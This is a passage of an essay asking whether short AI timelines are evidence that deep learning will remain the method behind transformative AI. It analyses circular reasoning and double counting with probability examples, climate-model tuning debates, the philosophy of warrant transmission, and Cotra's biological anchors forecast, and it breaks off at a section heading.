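# Do short AI timelines show that deep learning will persist? The problem of circular evidence

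## What the inference claims and who relies on it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it in roughly those terms in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for, was preparing to make AI risk a priority. The definition concerns only the effects of AI, so it could apply to any kind of system that has them, including one nobody has yet thought of. Many forecasters instead make predictions about a related concept, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

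A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI, or one of these substitutes, arrives. In his 2021 Cold Takes post *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work that drives science and technology forward. He put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds within the century. A short timeline, such as the one held by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, puts much of its probability within about ten years. Demski's colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in their debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), reports that Demski sees around a 50% chance by 2029 of a general intelligence that improves itself fast and without limit.

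Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. Developers use gradient descent to train a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. They measure the network's error on data, adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Large language models (LLMs), which are first trained to predict text, are one kind of deep learning system.

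Some people argue that deep learning will persist because transformative AI is coming soon, which leaves no time for another method to displace it. In this report, "persistence" means that developers will build transformative AI mainly with deep learning.

### What exactly has to persist

People argue about whether "the current paradigm" will last without saying how broadly they define it. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) arranges the landmarks in a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, and in 2017 the transformer, the network design that made LLMs possible. Two additions to LLM training follow. In 2022, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, turned LLMs into chatbots by using human ratings as the reward. In 2024, developers trained models to work through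 long chains of reasoning before answering. Each level sits roughly inside the one before it, so a narrower paradigm can never be more likely to persist than a broader one that contains it.

To quantify this, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the median remaining lifespan of something whose lifespan is unknown equals its current age. In its usual form, the rule gives something that has lasted *a* years a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Alexander calculates that the chance of an advance as big as the LLM reaches 25% after three years, and the chance of one as big as deep learning reaches 25% after five. The same formula can extend these estimates to fixed periods and to the other two levels, with neural networks dated from 1955.

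| What has to persist | Since | Chance of a comparable new advance within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | 7% | 12% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 24% | 38% |
| The transformer and LLMs | 2017 | 36% | 53% |
| LLMs with reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning | 2024 | 71% | 83% |

These figures are crude, and the bottom row is crudest, since it extrapolates from two years. The gradient is still about right. At the finest grain the paradigm changes all the time: Demski counts two major changes of training method at the leading laboratories in about four years. At the coarsest grain Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. (It is one in a loose sense, which is worth remembering when the argument turns to how closely a brain-like program would resemble today's systems.)

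The historical evidence that methods have short lives is mixed. The blog New Savanna (2019) quotes an analysis that found a different leading technique in almost every decade: neural networks in the 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected the pattern to continue and the era of deep learning to end in the 2020s, but more than halfway through the decade, that era has not ended.

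The well-known sceptics mostly doubt particular approaches within deep learning rather than deep learning itself. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, doubts that scaling up LLMs will ever produce human-level AI, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". Neither man is abandoning neural networks. On Alexander's reading, LeCun expects the first AGIs to come from within deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Such a hybrid is a hard case for persistence, because whether it counts depends on how "mainly" is interpreted.

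### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference from date to method runs as follows.

1. Deep learning is the dominant method in AI today.
2. A new method needs many years to get from its first papers to transformative AI.
3. No rival method is already most of the way there.
4. So if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, developers will have built it mainly with deep learning.
5. Transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years.
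6. So developers will probably build transformative AI mainly with deep learning.

Step 2 is the usual reason people give, but it is weaker than it sounds. In October 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum called it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to working AGI in seven years. They noted that about four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the procedure that makes gradient descent practical in layered networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. LeCun has also said that his own research programme, set out in 2022, would need at least a decade and probably much more.

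Alexander interprets the record differently. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. The laboratories now own the computers, so they could almost immediately apply enormous computing power to a method invented in 2030.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that LLMs will never become superintelligent and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" awaits discovery, and he takes the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. Once a method with that core does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. But he grants that getting a method to look relevant at all takes a great deal of work, and he guesses that superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. So he disputes step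 3 more than step 2. If the winning method looks like an unpromising niche until shortly before it reaches superintelligence, the absence of a visible rival is weak evidence that there isn't one.

A reply to Byrnes's post disagrees, arguing that a weaker, less efficient version of any new method would come first, that developers would run it on very large computers and probably combine it with LLMs, and that improving it would take a while. Chess and Go programs took years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. The reply seems more likely to be right, because most technologies arrive in a poor version first, and Byrnes expects an exception mainly because he thinks intelligence has a core, whose workings nobody can yet describe.

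Step 4 does not require step 2 to be certain. On the Lindy figures, deep learning would have a better than even chance of lasting ten years even if any comparable new advance replaced it as soon as it appeared. But this estimate assumes that deep learning can produce transformative AI. Someone who is sure it cannot should treat the early arrival of transformative AI as evidence that a successor had appeared, and should reject step 4 outright.

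### Three claims that sound alike

People who connect short timelines with current methods may be making any of three claims.

(a) If transformative AI comes soon, developers will probably build it with deep learning. This is step 4 and no more.

(b) Forecasters expect transformative AI soon, so deep learning will probably persist. This is the whole argument, steps 1 to 6.

(c) Safety researchers should prepare for current methods, because an early arrival is the case that leaves them least time.

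Only (b) is open to the charge of circularity, because it uses the forecast (step 5) as a premise. If the forecaster got the early date by extrapolating deep learning's progress, the date already depends on the assumption that deep learning will keep working, so it can't be new evidence for that assumption. Claim (a) doesn't use the forecast, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2090 can accept it. Claim (c) needs (a), some real chance of an early arrival, and a judgement about where work does the most good. Benson-Tilsen disputes that judgement on grounds of priorities rather than circularity. He thinks people working on existential risk put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

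### Who asserts which

In November 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known early case for working on current methods. He called it the case for "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%. He gave two reasons, neither of them a forecast of when it would be built: he knew of no convincing argument against it, and for thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

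Christiano brings in dates later, when he discusses what researchers should work on. He guesses that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and he adds that prosaic AGI is much more likely in the early cases. This is (c), and it rests on (a). He also prioritizes prosaic AGI because researchers can start at once, since they can already write down roughly what such a system would look like, and because whatever people eventually build will probably share many techniques with it.

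Christiano also says that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Here he reasons from the method to the date, the reverse of (b). There is nothing wrong with that either, but the argument would become circular if someone used the resulting early date to show that the method will last.

Karnofsky later called planning for such cases "nearcasting". It means working out strategy on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, for instance soon and by methods like those the laboratories now use. He argues that this assumption is most likely to hold if transformative AI comes especially soon, which is also when people would have the least time to react. His defense repeats (a) and (c).

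His most direct statement about persistence comes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), where he defends a forecast that compares AI training with the computing done by brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had predicted that if AGI came in 2040, it would come by a route that researchers did not yet know how to take. Karnofsky thought it wrong to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, even if AGI had arrived by then. He wrote that deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been among the leading contenders for most of the field's history. He granted that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but thought this was probably because the field was making less progress. He also considered dramatically new approaches a distinct possibility. These arguments all draw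 on the methods' track record, and he nowhere argues that deep learning will last because AGI is near.

Yudkowsky himself accepts something close to (a). As Karnofsky quotes him, deep learning could remain the leading method to the end, but only because the end came before 2030, and an AGI in 2025 might well have come from a known method. Both men agree that a very early arrival favours deep learning, but they disagree about how long it will lead.

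The most explicit version of (a) comes from a researcher who commented on Byrnes's post. Supposing that AGI arrives before 2035, this researcher puts the chance that LLMs were the key paradigm and basically scaled up to it at about 65%, and finds it hard to imagine moving above 90% or below 30%. For superintelligence, the estimate drops to about 30%. The odds for deep learning as a whole should be higher, since it includes more than LLMs. Even so, the AGI estimate leaves about 35% for other routes within a ten-year window, which is much less certainty than "there is no time for a replacement" implies.

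None of these writers asserts (b), but Byrnes describes a habit that has much the same effect. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. When asked directly, he says, they agree that methods might change, but they answer every other question about the future as if methods will not. Nobody has to argue for (b) in a field that already assumes persistence. A reader can also arrive at (b) by combining (a) from one author with a short forecast from another.

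### The complaint that the forecasts assume their method

Critics have attacked the forecast itself on these grounds. In the debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen reconstructs what he thinks confident forecasters believe: AI systems keep mastering new tasks, and although they may still do much worse on truly novel ones, the trend implies that present research programmes will very soon succeed at those too. He says this argument is missing a premise, probably that success will keep spreading to more and more creative work, and asks what justifies that induction.

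Demski begins with a simple extrapolation. Each generation of LLM writes at a higher school level than the last, so the next ones should surpass the best humans. He concedes that this argument fails as it stands, since models that learn from human text might well stall at a human level. He answers that laboratories change their methods when the old ones reach their limits. Training on text alone is limited by what people can write. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, which arrived with ChatGPT in 2022, raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of 2024 raise it again, because they learn from tasks that a program can grade without human judgement. Demski expects more changes of this sort.

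That is a better answer than a line on a graph, but it changes what the forecast assumes. Demski's early date relies on researchers continuing to invent, so it gives no evidence that any particular recipe for training LLMs will persist. It does assume that deep learning in general will persist, so it is weak evidence for that too. He agrees that timelines would be longer if deep learning kept needing far more data than humans and generalising worse, but he expects those weaknesses to be overcome. One of his reasons is the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers have brought transformer models to about the level of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, on roughly as much text as a human learns from.

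In the exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contributor made the same complaint about step 2. Byrnes had answered the seven-year claim with the example of LLMs, which went from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in seven years. The contributor replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. Believers in short timelines expect AGI to take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14 years from proof of concept. That total holds only if LLMs lead to AGI and the short timelines are right, and the contributor disputed both. Byrnes said he had offered the example as suggestive evidence, enough to start from even odds on seven years, and the contributor admitted that "extremely unlikely" rested on intuition.

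The contributor's point is valid beyond that dispute. No method had reached AGI at the time of the exchange, so anyone who uses LLMs to estimate how long a method takes to get there has assumed that LLMs will reach it, and roughly when. A more modest version of step 2 avoids this assumption by claiming only that LLMs had been in development for at least seven years and, by both parties' accounts, had not reached AGI. That gives a minimum time for one method, but it is little evidence of how fast a different one might be.

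## How to tell a circular inference from a sound one

A little probability theory turns the contributor's point into a general test. Let D stand for persistence, and let S stand for early arrival, meaning that transformative AI comes within about ten years. P(S) is then the probability of early arrival, and P(S|D) is the probability of early arrival supposing that persistence is true. Early arrival can happen with deep learning or without it, so

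P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D) + P(S|not D) × P(not D)

Someone who extrapolates the progress of deep learning to transformative AI has estimated only P(S|D), the probability of short timelines if deep learning persists. Christiano's estimate of when AI might come if prosaic AGI is possible has roughly this form. There is nothing wrong with a conditional forecast like this, but it doesn't estimate P(D), which requires other evidence, such as how long earlier methods lasted. It also doesn't estimate P(S|not D), which concerns methods the forecaster may never have considered.

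### A worked example

Suppose someone gives persistence a probability of 0.6. They think early arrival has a probability of 0.5 if deep learning persists and 0.1 if it doesn't. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Then

P(S) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

Deep learning accounts for 0.30 of that 0.34. So if transformative AI did arrive early, the probability that developers had built it mainly with deep learning would be 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88. Claim (a) is that this probability is high.

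Nobody has observed an early arrival, though, so P(D) is still 0.6. If ten years pass without transformative AI, P(D) falls to 0.30/0.66, or 0.45. The person gives the early case a probability of 0.34 and the late case 0.66. The average of 0.88 and 0.45 with those weights is 0.6, so a forecast computed from P(D) is no reason to change P(D).

Suppose this person reads a headline giving a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years. The forecaster got that figure by extrapolating deep learning's progress, so it is P(S|D), but the headline omits the condition. The person mistakes it for P(S), sees that their own P(S) is only 0.34, and defers to the forecaster.

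Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers this kind of revision. Ordinary Bayesian updating tells people what to believe about D once they are certain of S. Jeffrey's rule tells them what to believe when the probability of S merely shifts to a new value:

new P(D) = P(D|S) × new P(S) + P(D|not S) × new P(not S)

In this case, the result is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.67. The reader's confidence in persistence has risen from 0.6 to 0.67, although they were only told a number they already accepted.

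The error grows if they repeat the update. The first revision also raised their P(S|D) to 0.66, which no longer matches the forecast. So they reset the two conditional probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, keep the new P(D) of 0.67, and get a P(S) of 0.37. The forecaster still gives 50%, so deferring again raises P(D) to 0.72. After ten rounds it is 0.88, and it keeps climbing towards 1. This happens because P(S|D) and P(S) can both be 0.5 only if P(D) is 1, given that early arrival without deep learning has a probability below 0.5. Anyone who reads the conditional forecast as unconditional has therefore already assumed that deep learning will persist, and repeating the update only makes that assumption easier to see.

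This mistake shifts a doubtful reader's estimate more than a confident reader's. Someone who gives persistence a probability of 0.95 already has a P(S) of 0.48, so the mistake barely changes anything. Someone who gives it 0.2 raises that to 0.34 after one round.

Jeffrey's rule is sound, and the same arithmetic can support a good argument. Suppose the reader had raised P(S) from 0.34 to 0.5 because of method-neutral evidence, meaning evidence about the arrival date that is equally strong whichever methods get there. Then 0.67 would be the right value for P(D), provided the evidence did not change P(D|S) or P(D|not S). So claim (b), the argument from short forecasts to persistence, isn't circular in every version. Its effect is modest, though, because on these numbers even certainty of early arrival would raise the probability of persistence only to 0.88.

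By contrast, a forecaster might learn that deep learning is moving faster than expected and raise P(S|D) from 0.5 to 0.8. If the news doesn't change how likely deep learning is to persist, P(D) stays at 0.6 while P(S) rises to 0.52. Jeffrey's rule doesn't apply, because P(D|S) has changed as well. Timelines can therefore shorten a great deal without giving any reason to expect deep learning to last.

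### How likely is early arrival without deep learning?

The chance of early arrival without deep learning, 0.1 in the example, matters as much as the 0.5 chance with it. Only the first of these varies in the table, while P(D) stays at 0.6 and P(S|D) at 0.5.

| Chance of early arrival without deep learning | Overall chance of early arrival | Persistence, if arrival is early | Persistence, if arrival is late |
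|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

If early arrival is equally likely with and without deep learning, it is not evidence for or against deep learning's persistence. If P(S|not D), the probability of early arrival without deep learning, is 0.7, early arrival lowers the probability of persistence to 0.52. The inference depends on the ratio of P(S|D) to P(S|not D), and a forecast of deep learning's progress estimates only P(S|D).

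A figure of 0.7 may be defensible because "not D" covers two very different futures. In one, deep learning stalls and researchers spend decades looking for something else. In the other, deep learning is still improving when a better method overtakes it, and transformative AI might then arrive sooner than deep learning could have delivered it. Suppose the two futures are equally likely given not D, and the chance of early arrival is 0.02 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The overall chance given not D is then 0.31, close to the middle row of the table. Someone who gives more weight to the second future, as Byrnes does and as some researchers working on rival methods presumably do, should pick a row with a higher figure.

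### Counting the same data twice

So far the reader has had no evidence. More often, people have real evidence but double count it, meaning they let it raise their confidence twice, for instance once directly and once through a forecast built on it.

Suppose the record of deep learning's progress is three times as probable if D is true as if it is false. A P(D) of 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2. The data multiply these odds by three, giving 9 to 2, or a probability of 0.82. This update is legitimate. A forecaster then fits a line to the same data, extends it, and announces an early date. If the reader treats that date as a further three-to-one reason to believe D, the odds become 27 to 2 and the probability 0.93. The reader's remaining doubt has fallen from 18% to 7% with no new data.

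*Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) illustrates the error with a detective. Investigators find an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene, and the detective concludes from them that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most plausible suspect. The detective can't then cite the earring as a reason to suspect her even more. Two independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds, but multiplying by the same piece twice wrongly counts it as two.

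The detective's mistake is obvious because the earring looks the same both times it is counted. In forecasting, the repeated evidence is harder to recognize because it reappears as a "timeline", often from a different author. The first count can be hidden too. Most people who would give persistence 0.6 today have watched deep learning improve since 2012, so their 0.6 probably already includes the trend. If so, even the rise to 0.82 is double counting. To avoid this, they would have to work out what they would have believed without the data. Steele and Werndl recommend this kind of counterfactual starting point, but grant that philosophers disagree about how to construct one.

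It helps to separate the observed part of the trend line from the part the forecaster extrapolated. The observed part is evidence for D, but it should be counted only once. The extrapolated part follows from the observed part plus an assumption, so it adds no further evidence for D.

Even the observed part supports less than it seems to. Deep learning might keep improving until it produces transformative AI, or it might follow the same path for a few more years and then stall. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well, so the record can't favour either. The three-to-one support must come from comparison with other hypotheses, such as those on which deep learning would already have stalled. Steele and Werndl make the same point about climate models. Past temperatures help to choose between models of the future only to the extent that those models also imply different past temperatures.

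### The dispute over tuning climate models

Climate scientists use "double-counting" for something else. Their models contain quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that mostly cool the climate. Modellers calibrate, or tune, such a quantity by choosing the value that best reproduces the temperature record. Many of them think that the record can't then also count as evidence for the model. Randall and Wood (2007), whom Steele and Werndl quote, take this view of any observation used to tune a model.

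Steele and Werndl think this is wrong, and they argue against it using two very simple models. In one, a quantity grows in a straight line over time. In the other, it grows with the square of time. Each model has two adjustable numbers that can take the values 1 to 4, so it has sixteen versions, each of which allows for some random error. Tuning the straight-line model means using the data to work out which of its versions are more probable. To compare the two models, a scientist averages the probability that each model's versions give to the data, weighting the versions by how plausible they were beforehand. One model can win because its versions fit better on average, or because the versions that fit were more plausible to begin with. The scientist has then used the same data for both tuning and comparison without counting them twice.

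Scientists do use the same data to fit models and to choose between them. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures both to estimate the aerosol effect and to judge between the two groups. All the best-fitting models included natural influences. Steele and Werndl consider this use of the data justified, though other aspects of the study may be open to question.

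The philosopher John Worrall defends a stricter rule. He argues that when scientists use data to fill in the details of a general framework they already accept, the data support the detailed version but not the framework. Steele and Werndl agree when the framework is already accepted, since a claim that already has probability 1 can't become more probable, but they reject the rule when the framework itself is in question.

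Worrall's rule applies to a forecast that assumes persistence. Such a forecast gives D a probability of 1, so the data only determine how fast deep learning will progress. Testing whether the data support D requires comparing it with alternatives without assuming D, as Steele and Werndl do with their two models. That comparison may well favour deep learning, but it doesn't need an arrival date.

Steele and Werndl's later article, *Model-Selection Theory*, calls the usual rule against double-counting too crude. But *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl 2016) argues that part of the intuition behind the rule survives in cross-validation, where scientists fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest. A forecaster can do the same by fitting a trend to the data up to some date and checking it against what came later. This is a real test of the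 trend, but only for the period the data cover.

Steele and Werndl's harder problem is the "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the models being considered is right. To judge how much evidence supports a model overall, and not just against one rival, a scientist needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. But nobody can say precisely what an unspecified hypothesis predicts. Some climate scientists think they know enough to make a rough estimate, while others think the future climate will be too unlike anything in the record for any estimate to be possible.

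"Not D" includes a few methods that people are working on now and every method that nobody has thought of, so the 0.1 in the worked example is much less certain than the 0.5. A forecaster can compare deep learning with a particular rival, such as the brain-like core that Byrnes expects, but comparing it with everything else takes a guess. It is more honest to try several values for that guess, as in the table.

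### What makes an argument circular

Textbooks usually define begging the question by its form. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* describes it as the fallacy of assuming a premise equivalent to the conclusion. This definition covers the crudest cases, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with them, since such arguments are logically valid.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses probabilities to distinguish how convinced someone ends up from how much an argument has changed their mind, and calls the second quantity the argument's force. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but its force is zero because it leaves everyone as convinced as they were before. A conditional forecast also has zero force for persistence, because P(D) is 0.6 both before and after it. The circular argument looks forceful only because the reader has mistaken P(S|D) for P(S).

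Hahn and Oaksford also warn against condemning every argument that relies on its own conclusion. They say that such arguments are frequent in science and look hopeless only if people treat claims as simply true or false. In a companion article, *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), they trace the fault in bad circular arguments to their content, since widely accepted arguments share their structure. For example, suppose a forecaster assumes that deep learning will persist (D) and predicts that AI will pass some milestone next year with probability 0.8, when the probability without persistence would be 0.4. The prediction starts from D but could still fail, so if AI passes the milestone, that is new evidence, and it doubles the odds on D from 3:2 to 3:1.

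Philosophers discuss a closely related problem in terms of warrant, which is roughly whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, Wright (2003) distinguishes two properties a valid argument might have. An argument satisfies closure if there is warrant for its conclusion whenever there is warrant for its premises. It transmits warrant if someone who has warrant for the premises and sees that the argument is valid thereby acquires warrant for the conclusion, perhaps for the first time. An argument satisfies closure but fails to transmit warrant when its premises have warrant only because its conclusion already had it.

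The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) retells Wright's example of Jessica and Jocelyn, twins who look exactly alike. Someone sees a girl who looks like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid but useless, because the girl's looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only for someone who already has a reason to rule out Jocelyn. The same inference works if the girl's passport identifies her as Jessica, because the passport is evidence that can tell the twins apart.

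The argument from timelines fits this pattern once its premise is stated. Its evidence is deep learning's record of improvement, and its premise is that developers will build transformative AI with deep learning within ten years. That premise entails that deep learning will persist, but the record supports the premise only for someone who already has reason to think that deep learning will neither stall nor lose its lead. Evidence of early arrival that is neutral about the method would serve the same role as the passport, though less decisively, because early arrival doesn't entail deep learning.

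Unlike the girl's face, the record favours the conclusion somewhat, by three to one in the example above. Another case in the encyclopedia is closer in this respect. A visitor to a zoo sees what look like zebras and infers that they are not cleverly disguised mules. The visitor is right to believe this because disguising mules would be expensive and pointless, a reason that doesn't depend on believing the animals are zebras. Similarly, the good reasons to expect deep learning to last, such as its track record, don't depend on an AI timeline.

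Philosophers dispute how far Wright's account holds in general. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, says that philosophers generally accept that transmission can fail but still argue over the famous cases, such as G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which starts from the premise that here is a hand. Moretti and Piazza (2013), in *When Warrant Transmits and When It Doesn't*, offer a probabilistic counterexample that they think shows a defect in Wright's analysis. Their criticism doesn't rescue the timelines argument, because the calculation that leaves P(D) at 0.6 relies only on the probability axioms.

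### Does the charge condemn all induction?

Every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse assumes that gravity will keep working, and nobody calls the prediction circular. If extending a trend in deep learning begs the question, then perhaps every forecast does, including sound ones. *Pathological Circularity* (Edwards 1998) gives this objection some support. It starts from the intuition that all good arguments are weakly circular, which would mean that circularity alone isn't what is wrong with begging the question.

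The objection is correct that a conditional forecast is not flawed just because it has a condition. It is also correct that "deep learning has kept improving, so it will probably keep improving" is ordinary induction, which may be strong or weak but is not circular. Benson-Tilsen's criticism of confident forecasters concerns the strength of such an induction, and people often confuse that criticism with the charge of circularity.

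It fails against claim (b), because (b) uses the prediction to support the assumption that the prediction rests on. The astronomer would make the same mistake if she offered her prediction of an eclipse as new evidence that gravity will go on working. She would have evidence once she saw the eclipse.

Relying on induction in general also does not favor deep learning over its rivals. Domingos relied on it when he predicted the end of deep learning's era. A forecaster who extrapolates deep learning's progress relies on it too, but adds the premise that deep learning will keep improving until it produces transformative AI. That premise assumes that deep learning will persist and adds a date. One can test whether a forecast depends on it by supposing that something other than deep learning produces transformative AI and checking whether the early date still follows.

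Some premises fall in between, such as Demski's premise that researchers will keep inventing. If they are free to abandon deep learning, his early date no longer depends on its persistence. But then early arrival is also likely without deep learning, so it is weaker evidence about which method will win. So (b) needs evidence for an early date that doesn't come from deep learning's progress, and it also needs early arrival to be much less likely by any other route. Both conditions can hold, but a forecaster who avoids circularity by allowing for more methods will usually weaken the inference.

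Forecasters might also argue that they may take persistence for granted. Wright holds that people are entitled to accept certain foundational propositions without evidence. *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright 2014) discusses background propositions such as that there is a material world and that one's visual system is working properly. Persistence is unlike these, since people can and do forecast AI without assuming it. Even Wright's entitlements face what critics call the alchemy problem. *On Epistemic Alchemy* explains that his proposal seems to let people turn a mere permission to accept something into a justification for believing it. Someone who assumes persistence to make a forecast, and then becomes more confident of persistence because of that forecast, has made the same move.

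### Three questions for any forecast

1. Does the forecast assume D? If it does, it supplies P(S|D) and can't raise P(D), however carefully the forecaster made it. A published probability may mix the two cases, so it is worth asking how much of it would survive if deep learning were to fail.

2. Does the forecast use data that someone has already counted for D? A forecast can avoid assuming persistence and still rest on the same benchmark results that made persistence look likely in the first place. In that case only the part of the evidence that is new should move anyone.

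3. How likely is early arrival without D? If the answer is close to P(S|D), even a perfectly independent reason to expect transformative AI soon says almost nothing about deep learning. If it is much lower, early arrival favours persistence, by an amount that depends on a number which few forecasters publish and which nobody can estimate well.

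## Biological anchors: forecasting from the computing power of the brain

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s started from the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature. She used several such figures, her "biological anchors", to estimate how much computation developers would need. She estimated each input separately, so a reader can check which ones would still hold if another approach displaced deep learning.

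In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford to train one as hardware gets cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve. She calls a model transformative if it could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

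### How much compute training would take

Cotra's main estimates treat the future model as a very large version of the neural networks of 2020. She puts the brain's computing at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allows the model ten times that, in case human designs are less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks do a fairly steady number of operations per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable connection), so a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A scaling law, here a formula fitted to the training of existing networks, gives the amount of data it would need. Together,

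training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model does per second, and P is the number of parameters. H is the horizon, meaning how many seconds the model has to run before it gets useful feedback on one attempt. With a horizon of one year, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. (Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her median for this case is 10³⁸.)

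Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that handles customer service calls can get useful feedback on almost every word, but one that does original science might need to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, and gradient descent is far less efficient. GPT-3, the leading LLM of 2020, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job. So Cotra guessed that developers would need meta-learning, in which gradient descent searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution selected animals for that ability over whole generations, and a developer might likewise need attempts that last months or years.

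She divided the possible horizons into short, medium and long, and added three anchors based more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing power by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. It then multiplies that by about a thousand because current methods need far more experience than a child does. The genome anchor resembles the long-horizon case but has only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of those ancestors were about as simple as a nematode worm.

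| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | none given | 10% |

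The lifetime figure is higher than 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it.

### When developers could afford it

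Three trends then close the gap. Cotra's best guess is that the price of computing will halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms will halve the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Spending would also grow. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, in the projections laboratories can eventually spend $1 trillion or more on training large models.

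A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Half of the total weight lies below about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At Cotra's optimistic price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $30 billion would have bought 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020, one ten-millionth of that amount. Two trends that each double every two and a half years together give a factor of four in that time, so they would close the gap in about 29 years. If spending had reached $30 billion by then, the date would be 2049.

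Cotra's full model gave a similar answer. Alexander's first review of it, *Biological Anchors*, reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary puts the median at about 2055. Cotra's own overall median at the time was 2050.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved it to 2040 in August 2022, with a 35% chance by 2036. Her reasons included a lower bar, since she now had in mind AI that could automate AI research. She also thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, without much meta-learning, and deep learning had kept improving with scale, with no major counterexample. That last reason is part of the record that already persuades people that deep learning will persist, so anyone who has counted that record can't also count the ten-year shift as separate evidence.

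### Where the model relies on deep learning

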